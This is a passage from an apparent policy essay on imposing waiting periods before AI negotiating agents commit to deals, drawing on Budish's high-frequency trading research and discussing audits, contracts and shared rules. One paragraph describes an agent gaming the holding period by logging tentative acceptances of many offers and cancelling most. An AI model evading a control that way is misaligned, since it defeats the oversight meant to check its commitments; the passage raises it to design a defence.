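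A regulator can demand records that a counterpart can't see. Budish and colleagues obtained the London data through a request under the Financial Services and Markets Act. Unlike ordinary trading records, the data included orders that arrived too late, which showed who had lost each race. To check a deliberation floor, a regulator would similarly need records of the acceptances that the software had refused, because a list of completed deals would not show whether the software had ever blocked one.

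Timestamps can also mislead, because an agent could record tentative acceptances of 50 likely offers as soon as talks began, let the holding period run on all of them and cancel 49. A marketplace could prevent this by starting the holding period only when the seller has signed the final terms.

### One party or all of them

A factory can add a commit tool to its own agent without anyone's permission, and it benefits if the tool catches a bad contract. It mainly needs someone to maintain the records and stop busy colleagues from turning the tool off. If an outside operator runs the agent for a flat fee, the operator saves money by skipping the check, so the factory also needs a contract that requires the check and allows an audit.

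In open bargaining, the factory has reason to keep its minimum private, because a rival that knows about the wait can commit first. But when a minimum applies to all parties, each has to see that the others are waiting, or it will suspect them of committing early and do the same. A shared minimum also needs a trusted body to time the wait and to discourage commitments made elsewhere.

Businesses may not set up a common rule even when it would work. Budish describes a model, developed with Lee and Shim, in which the first stock exchange to adopt batch auctions would win customers and make money. Competitors could then copy it, which would eliminate both those profits and the fees that exchanges now charge for fast connections. The exchanges may therefore all keep the current system. Budish thinks a regulator might only need to make switching worthwhile for one exchange, although requiring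 all of them to switch would certainly work. A marketplace for AI agents that charged for faster access would have the same reason to resist such a rule.

*Boomerang* suggests introducing a common rule early, while the parties don't yet know who will have the advantage. Once one of them can commit more ruthlessly than the rest, it has a reason to oppose any rule that makes it wait.
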